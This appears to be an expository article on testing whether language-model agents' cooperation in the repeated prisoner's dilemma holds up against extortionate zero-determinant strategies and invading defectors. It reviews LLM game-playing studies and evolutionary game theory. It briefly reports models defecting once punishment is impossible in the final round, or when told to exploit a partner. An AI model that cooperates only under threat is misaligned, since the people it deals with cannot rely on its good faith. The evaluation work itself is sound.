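# Stress-testing language model agents' cooperation with extortionate strategies and invading defectors

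## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and language models that play it

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the repeated version, the same two players play multiple rounds and can respond to each other's past moves. Game theorists, biologists and political scientists have long used it to study how cooperation survives among self-interested players. In recent years, researchers have also had it played by large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies now deploy these models as agents that buy, negotiate and settle disputes for people, sometimes with another model on the other side.

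Many of the models cooperate often, at least with partners who also cooperate. But a cooperation rate alone is little evidence of how well they do against a player who sets out to exploit them.

### The game and its payoffs

Each cell below gives the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are conventionally written R (reward, 3), S (sucker's payoff, 0), T (temptation, 5) and P (punishment, 1). *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) describes these values as the most common in the literature.

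In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both defect, each gets 1 point, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Over two rounds, players who take turns exploiting each other get 5 points each, while players who cooperate in both rounds get 6 each.

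Repetition changes the sum because a move now can alter the other player's moves later. Suppose the opponent cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. Defecting against such an opponent gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every round after that (1 instead of 3). Whether the gain is worth it depends on how long the game is likely to last. Let w be the stopping probability, the chance that the game ends after any given round, so that the average game has 1/w rounds. Steady cooperation earns 3/w on average. Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining 1/w − 1 rounds. Cooperation does at least as well when

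3/w ≥ 5 + (1/w − 1), which simplifies to w ≤ 1/2.

So cooperation can be the selfish choice even when the expected future is fairly short. But this holds only if the opponent retaliates. Against an opponent who always cooperates, defection scores 5 instead of 3 in every round, however long the game lasts.

Cooperation also depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If both know, neither can be punished for defecting in that round, so both should defect. Since they should defect in the last round regardless, they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

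### Strategies that look back one round

A memory-one strategy is a rule that depends only on the outcome of the previous round, which is CC, CD, DC or DD, with the player's own move first. It consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome in that order. Six such strategies come up often, and all of them except always defect open with cooperation.

| Strategy | After CC, CD, DC, DD | In words |
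|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Ignores the other player |
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Ignores the other player |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Copies the other player's last move |
| Grim trigger | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Cooperates until anyone defects, then defects for good |
| Win-stay lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Repeats its move after 3 or 5 points, changes it after 0 or 1 |
| Forgiver | (1, 0, 1, 1) | Defects only after cooperating with a defector |

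The entries can also lie between 0 and 1. Generous tit-for-tat, for example, is tit-for-tat with a small positive number in the second and fourth places, so it sometimes cooperates after the opponent defects. Forgiver comes from *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013), which simulated selection in a version of the game where players move in turn and sometimes err. The populations settled into one of three end states. In two, everyone was uncooperative, playing always defect or grim trigger. In the third, a cooperative alliance formed in which Forgiver was the most common member.

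To see how the four numbers produce a game, let win-stay lose-shift meet always defect.

| Round | Win-stay lose-shift | Always defect | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C (opening move) | D | 0, 5 |
| 2 | D (after CD) | D | 1, 1 |
| 3 | C (after DD) | D | 0, 5 |
| 4 | D (after CD) | D | 1, 1 |

The pattern repeats indefinitely. Win-stay lose-shift cooperates every second round and scores nothing in those rounds, so it averages half a point per round while the defector averages 3. Tit-for-tat would have scored nothing only in the first round and then 1 point per round. Forgiver would have played exactly the same moves as win-stay lose-shift, so an observer of this match could not tell them apart. The two rules differ only after DC, which never happens against an opponent who never cooperates.

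Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, recalled that computer chess tournaments gave him the idea of inviting experts to submit programs for the repeated game. Tit-for-tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, won. It won again in a second tournament of 63 strategies, although it can never finish a match ahead of its opponent, because it cooperated successfully with nearly every other entry. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original Fortran programs and reran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in 63% of the reruns, and a related but more elaborate strategy by Otto Borufsen came first in 31%. Much of tit-for-tat's success depended on which strategies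 it played against. The average cooperation rate in the second tournament was 75%, and many entrants, knowing the results of the first, had written programs to resemble tit-for-tat or to do well with it. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, tit-for-tat fell behind Borufsen's entry. In a field of 272 strategies, the top places went mostly to programs that computers had trained, which cooperated with each other and seemed to exploit the weaker entries.

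### Three ways to make a language model play

A language model produces text in response to a prompt and has no built-in strategy for the game. Experimenters have turned that text into moves in three rather different ways.

The most direct of the three methods is live play. The experimenter describes the rules, lists both players' moves in every round so far, and asks for the next move, which is then added to the record. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models this way on 38 games, including ten cooperation games, one of which was the prisoner's dilemma. The options had arbitrary labels such as J and F so that the model could not take a cue from the words "cooperate" and "defect". Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had earlier found that GPT-4 played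 much like grim trigger in ten-round games, though it resumed cooperating when the prompt mentioned that the other player might make mistakes. Live play is the closest of the three methods to what a deployed agent does, but it tests only the situations that happen to come up. If a model meets only cooperators, the experiment provides no evidence of how it responds to defection.

Elicitation avoids this problem by asking about every situation separately. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told each model the rules, with L and R as the options, and what had supposedly happened in the previous round. They asked for the model's choice 50 times in each of five cases: the opening round and the four outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD. The share of cooperative answers in each case gives the strategy directly. For example, GPT-4o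 cooperated all 50 times in the opening round and after CC, and never in the other three cases, which matches grim trigger exactly. From these five shares, one can calculate how the model would do against any opponent, including ones it has never played.

This approach assumes that a rule elicited from one round of history still holds when the model is shown more. Pal and colleagues tested this assumption by showing models two rounds of history, and it failed for at least one of them. When shown only the last round, Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated after mutual cooperation. When shown both rounds, it defected after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the earlier round.

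The remaining method is to ask the model for a whole strategy in advance. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe in words how to play, specifying an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude in each request. GPT-4o then translated the descriptions into Python programs, 25 for each combination of attitude, model and prompt style, and the programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. The researchers chose this method partly because, in earlier work, models choosing one move at a time had missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. Users can also read and test programs before deploying them. However, the programs are evidence of how a model writes strategies, and a model that writes a careful program may still play carelessly when it picks each move itself.

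Results do not always carry over from one experiment to another. In the elicitation experiment, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated at least 49 times out of 50 whenever the other player had just cooperated. In Affonso's live games, it cooperated only 14% of the time after the other player cooperated and 22% after the other player defected, which is nearly the reverse of reciprocity. The switch to live games cannot fully explain the difference, because Pal and colleagues also ran live games of ten rounds and Llama cooperated in all of them. The two studies also differ in wording, opponents, the randomness of the models' sampling and the mix of games, and it is hard to say which of these caused the difference.

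### Why a high cooperation rate is ambiguous

For example, the strategies "always cooperate" and "grim trigger" could each play ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates and ten against one who always defects.

| Player | Partner | Cooperation rate | Own points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always cooperates | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| Grim trigger | Always cooperates | 100% | 30 | 30 |
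| Always cooperate | Always defects | 100% | 0 | 50 |
| Grim trigger | Always defects | 10% | 9 | 14 |

Among cooperators no amount of data will separate the two. One defector separates them in two rounds.

Pal and colleagues elicited a different strategy from each of five models, including Forgiver from Claude Sonnet 4 and grim trigger from GPT-4o. When the same five played each other live, in games that the prompt described as lasting at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round of all 15 pairings. Their strategies still differed, but the differences didn't show because no model defected. Strategies written as programs showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o's 25 cooperative programs cooperated in practically every round with one another, but in only 37% of rounds against its aggressive programs.

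Affonso's headline result, that cooperation rates run from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, deserves the same caution. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. If those rates held against every opponent, the model would cooperate in about 84% of rounds with a partner who cooperates nine times in ten, and in about 22% with one who cooperates twice in ten. The 71.5% therefore depends partly on the opponents, which differed between models. The nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6, faced only scripted strategies, while the other sixteen also played each other. This hardly matters for GPT-5 Nano, which almost always defected, whatever the other player had done.

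An average cooperation rate can also hide changes in a model's behavior over the course of a game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games through round nine of ten, but in none of them in round ten, when the other player could no longer punish it. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Affonso points out that cooperation that depends on the threat of punishment can produce the same overall rate as cooperation that doesn't, but break down under different conditions.

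We therefore want to know two things about a cooperative agent. The first is whether a single opponent who understands how the agent plays can take more than a fair share from it. The second is whether, when many copies of the agent play one another, a few exploiters among them can earn more than the copies do, and so spread as people adopt whatever seems to work.

Researchers disagree about how best to test whether an agent's cooperation is robust. Some would make extortion the decisive test, because certain strategies, called zero-determinant strategies, let one player impose an unequal split of the gains that the other can escape only by giving up gains of its own. Others would put invasion first, because a strategy that succeeds in one match matters little if it cannot do well in a population, which is the concern of the theory of evolutionary stability. Sceptics doubt that either test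 reveals much about deployed agents, and there is already some evidence for their view. When Pal and colleagues added one sentence to their prompt telling the model to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five models defected in every round after the first.

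## The case for testing with extortion

Press and Dyson showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012) that one player, the extortioner, can fix the ratio in which the two share the gains. An opponent that cares only about its own points does best by cooperating in every round, which also gives the extortioner its highest score.

Extortion is a harder test than plain defection. An agent loses no points by retaliating against a defector, because the defector never cooperates. An extortioner cooperates often enough that the agent scores higher by giving in than by fighting, so an agent built to raise its own score has a reason to accept the unfairness. The strategy also needs no information about its opponent. A tester can run the same extortioner against every model, choose in advance how unfair it should be, and use the scores to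 measure how far each model gave way.

### How one player fixes the ratio

A player with a memory-one strategy cooperates with probability p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) or p(DD), depending on the outcome of the last round. Let f(CC), f(CD), f(DC) and f(DD) be the shares of rounds that end in each outcome over a long game. The player cooperates in the CC and CD rounds, so its rate of cooperation is f(CC) + f(CD).

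There is a second way to count the same moves. After every round, the strategy gives the chance that the player cooperates in the next one, and the average of those chances is p(CC)f(CC) + p(CD)f(CD) + p(DC)f(DC) + p(DD)f(DD). In a game of n rounds, the first count covers rounds 1 to n and the second covers rounds 2 to n + 1. They share all but one round each, so they differ by at most 1/n, which vanishes as the game goes on. Setting them equal gives

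[p(CC) − 1] f(CC) + [p(CD) − 1] f(CD) + p(DC) f(DC) + p(DD) f(DD) = 0.

The player alone chooses the four p's. The opponent can change the f's, but only in ways that keep this equation true. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin, 2012) gives this proof and credits it to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012).

The remaining step is to choose the p's so that the equation relates the players' payoffs. Let x be the player's average payoff and y the opponent's. Each can secure an average of at least 1 by always defecting, so x − 1 and y − 1 measure their gains beyond that. Suppose the player wants three times the opponent's gain, which means (x − 1) − 3(y − 1) = 0. Each outcome adds a known amount to the left side. Mutual cooperation, for example, puts both players 2 points above 1, so it adds 2 − 3 × 2 = −4.

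| Outcome | Own points above 1 | Opponent's points above 1 | Own minus 3 × opponent's | Divided by 26 | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4/26 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −13/26 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fifth column gives the four coefficients in the equation above. For the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), the equation is (x − 1) − 3(y − 1) = 0 with both sides divided by 26. The divisor does not affect the ratio. It only has to be large enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1, and here any value of at least 13 works.

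For a general extortion factor chi, and with phi standing for 1 over the divisor, the strategy is

(1 − 2·phi·(chi − 1), 1 − phi·(4·chi + 1), phi·(chi + 4), 0).

Setting chi to 1 and phi to 1/5 gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is tit-for-tat. It is therefore the fair member of the same family, the one that forces equal payoffs.

Press and Dyson derived the condition differently. If both players use memory-one strategies, the long-run average of any quantity is a ratio of two determinants. A determinant is a number calculated from a square table of numbers, and it is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. In the top determinant, one column contains only the player's own p(CC) − 1, p(CD) − 1, p(DC) and p(DD), and another contains the quantity to average. A player who makes the first column a multiple of the second forces that average to zero, hence the name "zero-determinant". Press found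 the first examples by accident. In an online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), he recalled writing a program to search for stable strategies that kept crashing, always at points on one plane. The program relied on the assumption that a player's strategy affects that player's own score, which is false on this plane.

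The counting proof has an advantage over the determinant here because it assumes nothing about the opponent. A language model that reads the whole record of moves may detect the pattern, recognise the strategy from its training data, or change its plan every round, and the three-to-one relation will still hold. Press and Dyson proved separately, in two appendices, that the relation holds even if the opponent has a longer memory or constantly switches strategies.

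### Why giving in pays

The extortioner controls the ratio but not the amounts. Against an opponent who always cooperates, only CC and DC can occur. If c is the extortioner's rate of cooperation, then c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), so c = 7/11. The extortioner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or 3.73, and the victim (7 × 3)/11 = 21/11, or 1.91. Their gains above 1 are 30/11 and 10/11, which is three to one as intended. The same calculation for other opponents gives:

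| Opponent | Extortioner's average | Opponent's average | Gains above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.73 and 0.91 |
| Flips a coin each round | 2.56 | 1.52 | 1.56 and 0.52 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |

No opponent can do better than 1.91. Every possible pair of averages is a mixture of the four outcomes (3, 3), (0, 5), (5, 0) and (1, 1), so on a graph it lies inside the four-sided figure with those corners. The extortioner's line starts at (1, 1) and leaves the figure on the edge between (3, 3) and (5, 0), where the opponent always cooperates.

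An extortioner benefits little from a best reply if a learning opponent gets stuck before reaching it. Suppose an opponent that always defects tries a single cooperative move after mutual defection. It loses 1 point in that round, but there is a 7/26 chance that the extortioner cooperates in the next one. Once the extortioner starts cooperating, it does so for two rounds on average, each worth 4 extra points to the defector. The defector's expected gain from those rounds is 2.15 points, which leaves a net gain of 1.15 after the initial loss, and the extortioner's expected net gain is exactly three times as large.

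Press and Dyson simulated opponents that improve their own score in small steps against an extortioner with chi = 5. In every run, the opponent ended at the extortioner's preferred point, where the extortioner scores 3.94 and the opponent 1.59. Press and Dyson had no general proof that this must happen. Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2021), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, credit Chen and Zinger with proving it for long games, and extended the proof to games in which later rounds count for less. Whatever strategy the opponent starts from, a path of improvements to its own payoff can only end in steady cooperation. The proof requires T + S > 2P, which holds for the usual payoffs of T = 5, S = 0 and P = 1.

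So an agent can lose out because it is good at learning. But a greedier extortioner risks losing the victim's cooperation. As chi grows, the extortioner's best possible average rises only towards 4.33, while the victim's falls towards 1, where the victim has no reason left to cooperate.

### Equalizers and generous strategies

Extortioners are one of several kinds of zero-determinant strategy. In *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, Chen, Wang and Fu (2022) write all zero-determinant strategies as x − O = chi(y − O), where O is a baseline payoff between 1 and 3. Extortioners set O to P, the payoff for mutual defection.

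An equalizer is the limiting strategy as chi grows without bound, and it holds the opponent's average at O whatever the opponent does. Game theorists had known of equalizers since the 1990s. An equalizer can set the opponent's average anywhere from 1 to 3, but no player can fix its own average this way.

A generous ZD strategy sets the baseline at R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Since the two players cannot both average more than 3, the relation now determines how they share any shortfall, with the generous player taking the larger part. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) credits the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin with introducing these strategies in response to Press and Dyson.

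| Strategy | Relation enforced | After CC, CD, DC, DD | Averages against always cooperate | Averages against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner, chi = 3 | x − 1 = 3(y − 1) | (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |
| Equalizer at 2 | y = 2 | (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) | 3.67, 2 | 0.75, 2 |
| Generous, chi = 2 | x − 3 = 2(y − 3) | (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) | 3, 3 | 0.78, 1.89 |

Each could serve as a test on its own. An agent's moves against the equalizer don't affect its own long-run score, so an agent that defects there is not defecting to raise that score. An opponent who defects against the generous strategy drops from 3 to 1.89 but finishes well ahead of the generous player, so an agent that prioritizes winning the match over scoring highly is likely to defect.

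### Refusing the split

Press and Dyson call an opponent "evolutionary" if it adjusts its strategy to raise its own score and gives no thought to the other player's. They contrast it with an opponent that has a theory of mind, meaning that it believes the extortioner has a strategy and might change it. For such an opponent, the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing.

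The opponent refuses by defecting. With chi = 3, it then earns 0.91 points per round less than if it gave in, and the extortioner earns 2.73 less. If the extortioner backs down and plays fair, the opponent earns 3 points per round instead of 1.91, so less than one round of fair play makes up for a round of refusal. But this depends on the extortioner noticing. If it has chosen its strategy and "gone to lunch", in Press and Dyson's phrase, refusing only lowers both scores.

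This makes test scores harder to interpret. The scripted extortioner in an experiment never changes its strategy, so a model that holds out against it will score less than one that submits. Holding out might still benefit the model against a counterpart who can reconsider. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model was exploited, and a tester has to look at the extortioner's gain as well. Researchers have also put people in the victim's position.

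### Short games, uncertain endings and noise

The relation between the payoffs is exact only in the long run. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, showed that in a finite game the expected departure from it, summed over all rounds, never exceeds a constant that depends only on the strategy. For the chi = 3 strategy above, the constant is 26 points. That is at most 0.026 points per round in matches of 1,000 rounds, such as those Willis and colleagues ran, but up to 2.6 points per round in ten-round games like Affonso's, where the bound guarantees very little.

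In a ten-round game, the opening move can push the ratio of gains well above or below the three to one that the experimenter set. If the victim always cooperates, an extortioner that opens with defection averages 4.03 to the victim's 1.46, so its gain over mutual defection is about 6.6 times the victim's. If it opens with cooperation, the averages are 3.56 and 2.17, and the factor drops to 2.2. Reducing the divisor from 26 to 13 gives the strategy (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), which enforces the same long-run ratio but allows half as much deviation from it in a short game. That makes it the better choice for tests with few rounds.

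Many experiments end the game at random instead of after a set number of rounds. Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, showed that a player can then enforce the relation exactly, in expectation, by adjusting its cooperation probabilities. The payoffs in any single match can still be far from that relation. If w is the stopping probability, an extortioner must open with defection and divide each of its four probabilities by 1 − w, while a generous player must open with cooperation. With w = 0.1, the chi = 3 extortion strategy becomes roughly (0.94, 0.56, 0.30, 0). Against a full cooperator, the extortioner again averages 3.73 and the cooperator 1.91.

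Frequent stopping rules out mild extortion first. For the usual payoffs, Ichinose and Masuda's conditions mean that the stopping probability w must be below 1/2 and the extortion factor chi must be at least (2 + w)/(2 − 4w). The minimum factor is 1.31 at w = 0.1, 2.25 at w = 0.25, and 6 at w = 0.4. Three-to-one extortion is possible only if w is at most 4/13, or about 0.31.

Noise does more damage, because an extortioner must never cooperate after mutual defection and a flipped move can make it do so. Suppose each move has a 10% chance of flipping, as in some of Willis and colleagues' matches, and both players see the moves actually made. The unadjusted chi = 3 strategy still does well against an opponent who tries to cooperate every time, averaging 3.57 to the opponent's 1.77. But it loses to an opponent who tries to defect every time, averaging 1.17 to the opponent's 1.70.

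In *Extortion under Uncertainty*, Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014) studied games in which players sometimes misread each other's moves. They found that a player who allows for these errors can still enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs and ensure that any gain for the opponent brings a larger gain for itself, which they call weak extortion. Strong extortion, in which the player never finishes behind, is impossible with any noise, and the conditions for weak extortion become stricter as errors become more common.

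### What "dominate" meant

Press and Dyson used the word "dominate" in their title, and some readers took it literally. William Poundstone, who had written a book on the prisoner's dilemma, concluded in a commentary for Press and Dyson's online discussion that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all". Press replied that it would be a shame if people took the paper as an endorsement of greed.

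In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman, 2012), the mathematician Mike Shulman found the result astounding but thought the publicity about it was wrong. He pointed out that winning matches, as an extortioner does, is different from scoring many points. Always defect also never finishes a match behind its opponent. In a tournament that Stewart and Plotkin ran, always defect won the most matches but scored the fewest total points, and an extortioner with chi = 2 came second in matches won and second to last in points. The generous ZD strategy with chi = 2 scored slightly more than generous tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat doesn't submit to extortion, since it and the extortioner end up defecting against each other. Chen and colleagues add that against opponents who won't give in to extortion, a ZD player does best by moving chi towards 1, the fair split.

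These objections are sound, but they count against extortion as a way to win tournaments, which is not a tester's goal. Extortion, unlike always defect, rewards its opponent for cooperating. Shulman accepts that extortion works against a single opponent who adapts to raise its own score, and this is the part of the result that is relevant to agents.

In the same discussion, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, two of the founders of evolutionary game theory, objected to the term "evolutionary opponent". They argued that Press and Dyson's opponents adapt but do not evolve, because evolution happens to populations. When a strategy succeeds in a population, more players adopt it, so its users meet each other more often. Two extortioners with chi = 3 would each have to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything.

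## The case for testing with invaders

Whether a strategy spreads depends on its average score against everyone it meets, including its own copies. A match against an extortioner shows only how two players divide their points, so it can't show whether extortioners will become more common and how often a cooperative agent will meet them.

Win-stay lose-shift, for example, scores 1.45 points per round against the chi = 3 extortioner, which scores 2.36. But win-stay lose-shift earns 3 points per round against a copy of itself, while two extortioners playing each other earn only 1 each. In a large population containing both strategies, win-stay lose-shift earns more on average whatever their proportions, and the extortioners die out. So beating each opponent is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strategy to last.

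### Two conditions for stability

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced evolutionary game theory in the 1970s by treating payoffs as reproductive success. In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) point out that the same mathematics describes imitation, where players copy whoever is doing better and don't need to analyse the game.

Suppose nearly everyone plays a resident strategy I, and a small share e of the population plays an invader J. Let V(I, J) be the average payoff of I against J. Then

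- residents average (1 − e) V(I, I) + e V(I, J), and
- invaders average (1 − e) V(J, I) + e V(J, J).

When e is tiny, the first terms settle the comparison unless they are equal, in which case the second terms do. The resident is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every other strategy J, either

1. V(I, I) > V(J, I), or
2. V(I, I) = V(J, I) and V(I, J) > V(J, J).

Tit-for-tat passes against always defect in a long game because it earns 3 points per round from its own copy, while a defector earns only about 1 from it. Always cooperate fails because a defector earns 5 points per round from it, while its own copy earns only 3.

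Always defect averages 3 points against win-stay lose-shift, exactly what win-stay lose-shift earns against its own copy, so the second condition applies. To resist invasion, win-stay lose-shift would have to earn more against defectors than they earn against each other, but it earns 0.5 and they earn 1. Always defect can therefore invade, though its advantage is very small at first.

This verdict depends on the payoffs, so a tester who changes them can change which agents pass. Many of the papers below use the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c points and gives the other player b points. With b = 3 and c = 1, win-stay lose-shift earns 2 points against a copy of itself, while always defect earns only 1.5 against win-stay lose-shift, so the invasion fails.

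### Extortioners among cooperators

Always cooperate is the easiest prey for an extortioner, so it makes a useful worked example. The extortioner with chi = 3 averages 41/11 (3.73) against a cooperator, who averages 21/11 (1.91). Two cooperators earn 3 each and two extortioners earn 1 each. If s is the extortioners' share of a large population,

- an extortioner averages s × 1 + (1 − s) × 41/11, and
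- a cooperator averages s × 21/11 + (1 − s) × 3.

Extortioners outscore cooperators by (8 − 18s)/11 points, where s is the extortioners' share of the population. This lead is positive when extortioners are rare and falls to zero at s = 4/9. Under the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average, the population settles at that point. Everyone then averages 2.52 points, compared with 3 in a population of only cooperators.

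Neither strategy is evolutionarily stable, since each can invade the other. Always defect can also invade the mixture, because it would earn 1 point from each extortioner and 5 from each cooperator, an average of 3.22.

### Finite populations

In a finite population, luck matters as well as payoff, so a good strategy can die out while rare and a poor one can take over. The usual model is the Moran process. At each step, the process copies one member, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces a member picked at random. Eventually everyone descends from a single starting member. The fixation probability is the chance that an invader's descendants take over the population.

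Let F(j) be the chance of a takeover when there are j invaders. Each step can raise j by one, lower it by one, or leave it alone. Let r(j) be the residents' average payoff divided by the invaders' when there are j invaders, which is also the chance of losing an invader divided by the chance of gaining one. As F(j) must equal its own average value after the next step,

F(j + 1) − F(j) = r(j) × [F(j) − F(j − 1)].

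These differences add up to 1, because F(0) = 0 and F(N) = 1 in a population of N. Solving for a single invader gives the formula that Traulsen and Hauert derive:

F(1) = 1 / [1 + r(1) + r(1)r(2) + … + r(1)r(2)…r(N − 1)].

If the invader always earns the same as the residents, every r is 1 and the formula gives 1/N, the neutral benchmark. Selection favours an invader whose fixation probability is above 1/N and opposes one whose probability is below it.

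One extortioner among three cooperators earns 3.73, while the cooperators average 2.64, so r(1) = 0.71. With two extortioners r(2) = 0.81, and with three r(3) = 1. The extortioner's fixation probability is 1/(1 + 0.71 + 0.57 + 0.57), or 35%, compared with 25% for a neutral strategy. The same formula gives the other entries below.

| Population size | Neutral benchmark | One extortioner among cooperators | One cooperator among extortioners |
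|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 35% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 16% | 15% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.013% | 45% |

Extortion does well in the smallest population because an extortioner rarely meets another extortioner there. Suppose a lone cooperator gains g points above mutual defection from each of N − 1 extortioners. Each extortioner gains 3g from the cooperator and nothing from the others, so its average gain is 3g/(N − 1). The cooperator's average gain is g, which is higher when N is more than 4. In their paper on the evolution of extortion, Hilbe and colleagues found the same limit for win-stay lose-shift, which always out-earns an extortioner if the population is larger than 1 + chi, where chi is the extortion factor (3 in this example).

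The bottom row could mislead a tester into thinking cooperators are safe, because a single extortioner in a population of 100 almost never takes over. It still has about an 18% chance of multiplying until extortioners make up 44% of the population. Traulsen and Hauert note that when two strategies can coexist like this, the average time until one disappears grows exponentially with population size. Testers therefore need to check fixation probabilities against the invader's payoff at each share of the population.

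### Why extortion gives way

Several groups responded to Press and Dyson by asking how zero-determinant strategies would fare in an evolving population. Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, began with an equalizer, which holds every opponent to an average of 2 points per round. It averages 2.45 against win-stay lose-shift and so beats it in every long match. But equalizers hold each other to 2, while win-stay lose-shift players earn 3 from each other. Even when equalizers started as 90% of the population, win-stay lose-shift drove them to extinction.

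Extortioners do even worse. No extortioner with a finite chi is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), because two extortioners earn 1 point each when they play each other, and an opponent can always earn more than 1 by cooperating with them.

Adami and Hintze also found that mutation can remove an equalizer that would win a contest between fixed strategies. They seeded populations of 1,024 players with their equalizer and let its cooperation probabilities mutate. Over about 500 generations, it evolved into a generous cooperator, which the original equalizer would have narrowly beaten without mutation. Zero-determinant strategies such as the equalizer require an exact relation between their four probabilities, and most mutations break that relation.

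Adami and Hintze make an exception for players that can recognise their own kind. A tagged equalizer cooperates with other tagged players and plays its usual strategy against everyone else. It drives out always defect if it starts with more than 20% of the population, or more than 69% if the defectors can also recognise and cooperate with each other. A tagged chi = 3 extortioner would need no minimum share against ordinary defectors, because it earns 1 point from them, the same as they earn from each other, and 3 from its own kind. Adami and Hintze expect such advantages to be short-lived, because opponents can evolve to copy the tag. Still, the assumption that extortioners ruin each other is false for agents that share a signal.

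Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion can also help cooperation to emerge. It can be hard for win-stay lose-shift to invade a population of defectors, because a lone player using it earns less than the defectors do. Extortioners earn the same as defectors in such a population, so they can become common by chance. Win-stay lose-shift can then invade, because extortioners sometimes cooperate with it. In large populations, extortioners helped cooperation in this way but were never the most common strategy. When Hilbe and colleagues allowed every memory-one strategy, selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer.

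Extortion can also last when the two sides come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners then never meet each other. But once the victims cooperate every time, always defecting earns 5 points from them and extortion only 3.73, so the extortioners have an incentive to switch. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion lasts if the extortioners' population adapts more slowly than the victims'. In their simulation of hosts and symbionts, the slower hosts ended up with more than 90% of the gains. This weakens any general claim that selection removes extortion. A market between buying agents and selling agents could resemble the two-population model more than the single-population model.

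Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous ZD strategies replace extortioners within a single population. They used the donation game and assumed weak selection, where payoffs only slightly affect who is copied. They call a resident strategy "evolutionary robust" if no single invader has a fixation probability above 1/N, where N is the population size. A generous ZD strategy, which takes chi times the opponent's share of any shortfall, is robust if chi is more than 1 and at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1), which is 1.97 in a population of 100. So a robust strategy can be forgiving, but its loss can be at most about twice the defector's.

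When Stewart and Plotkin let populations explore all memory-one strategies, the populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than expected by chance. Win-stay lose-shift did not meet the robustness standard, but selection still favoured strategies close to it.

These results depend on how strategies spread. *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) compares two updating rules for players on networks. When players imitated their neighbours, neither extortion nor unconditional cooperation survived. Under a short-sighted updating rule, both could coexist with always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift.

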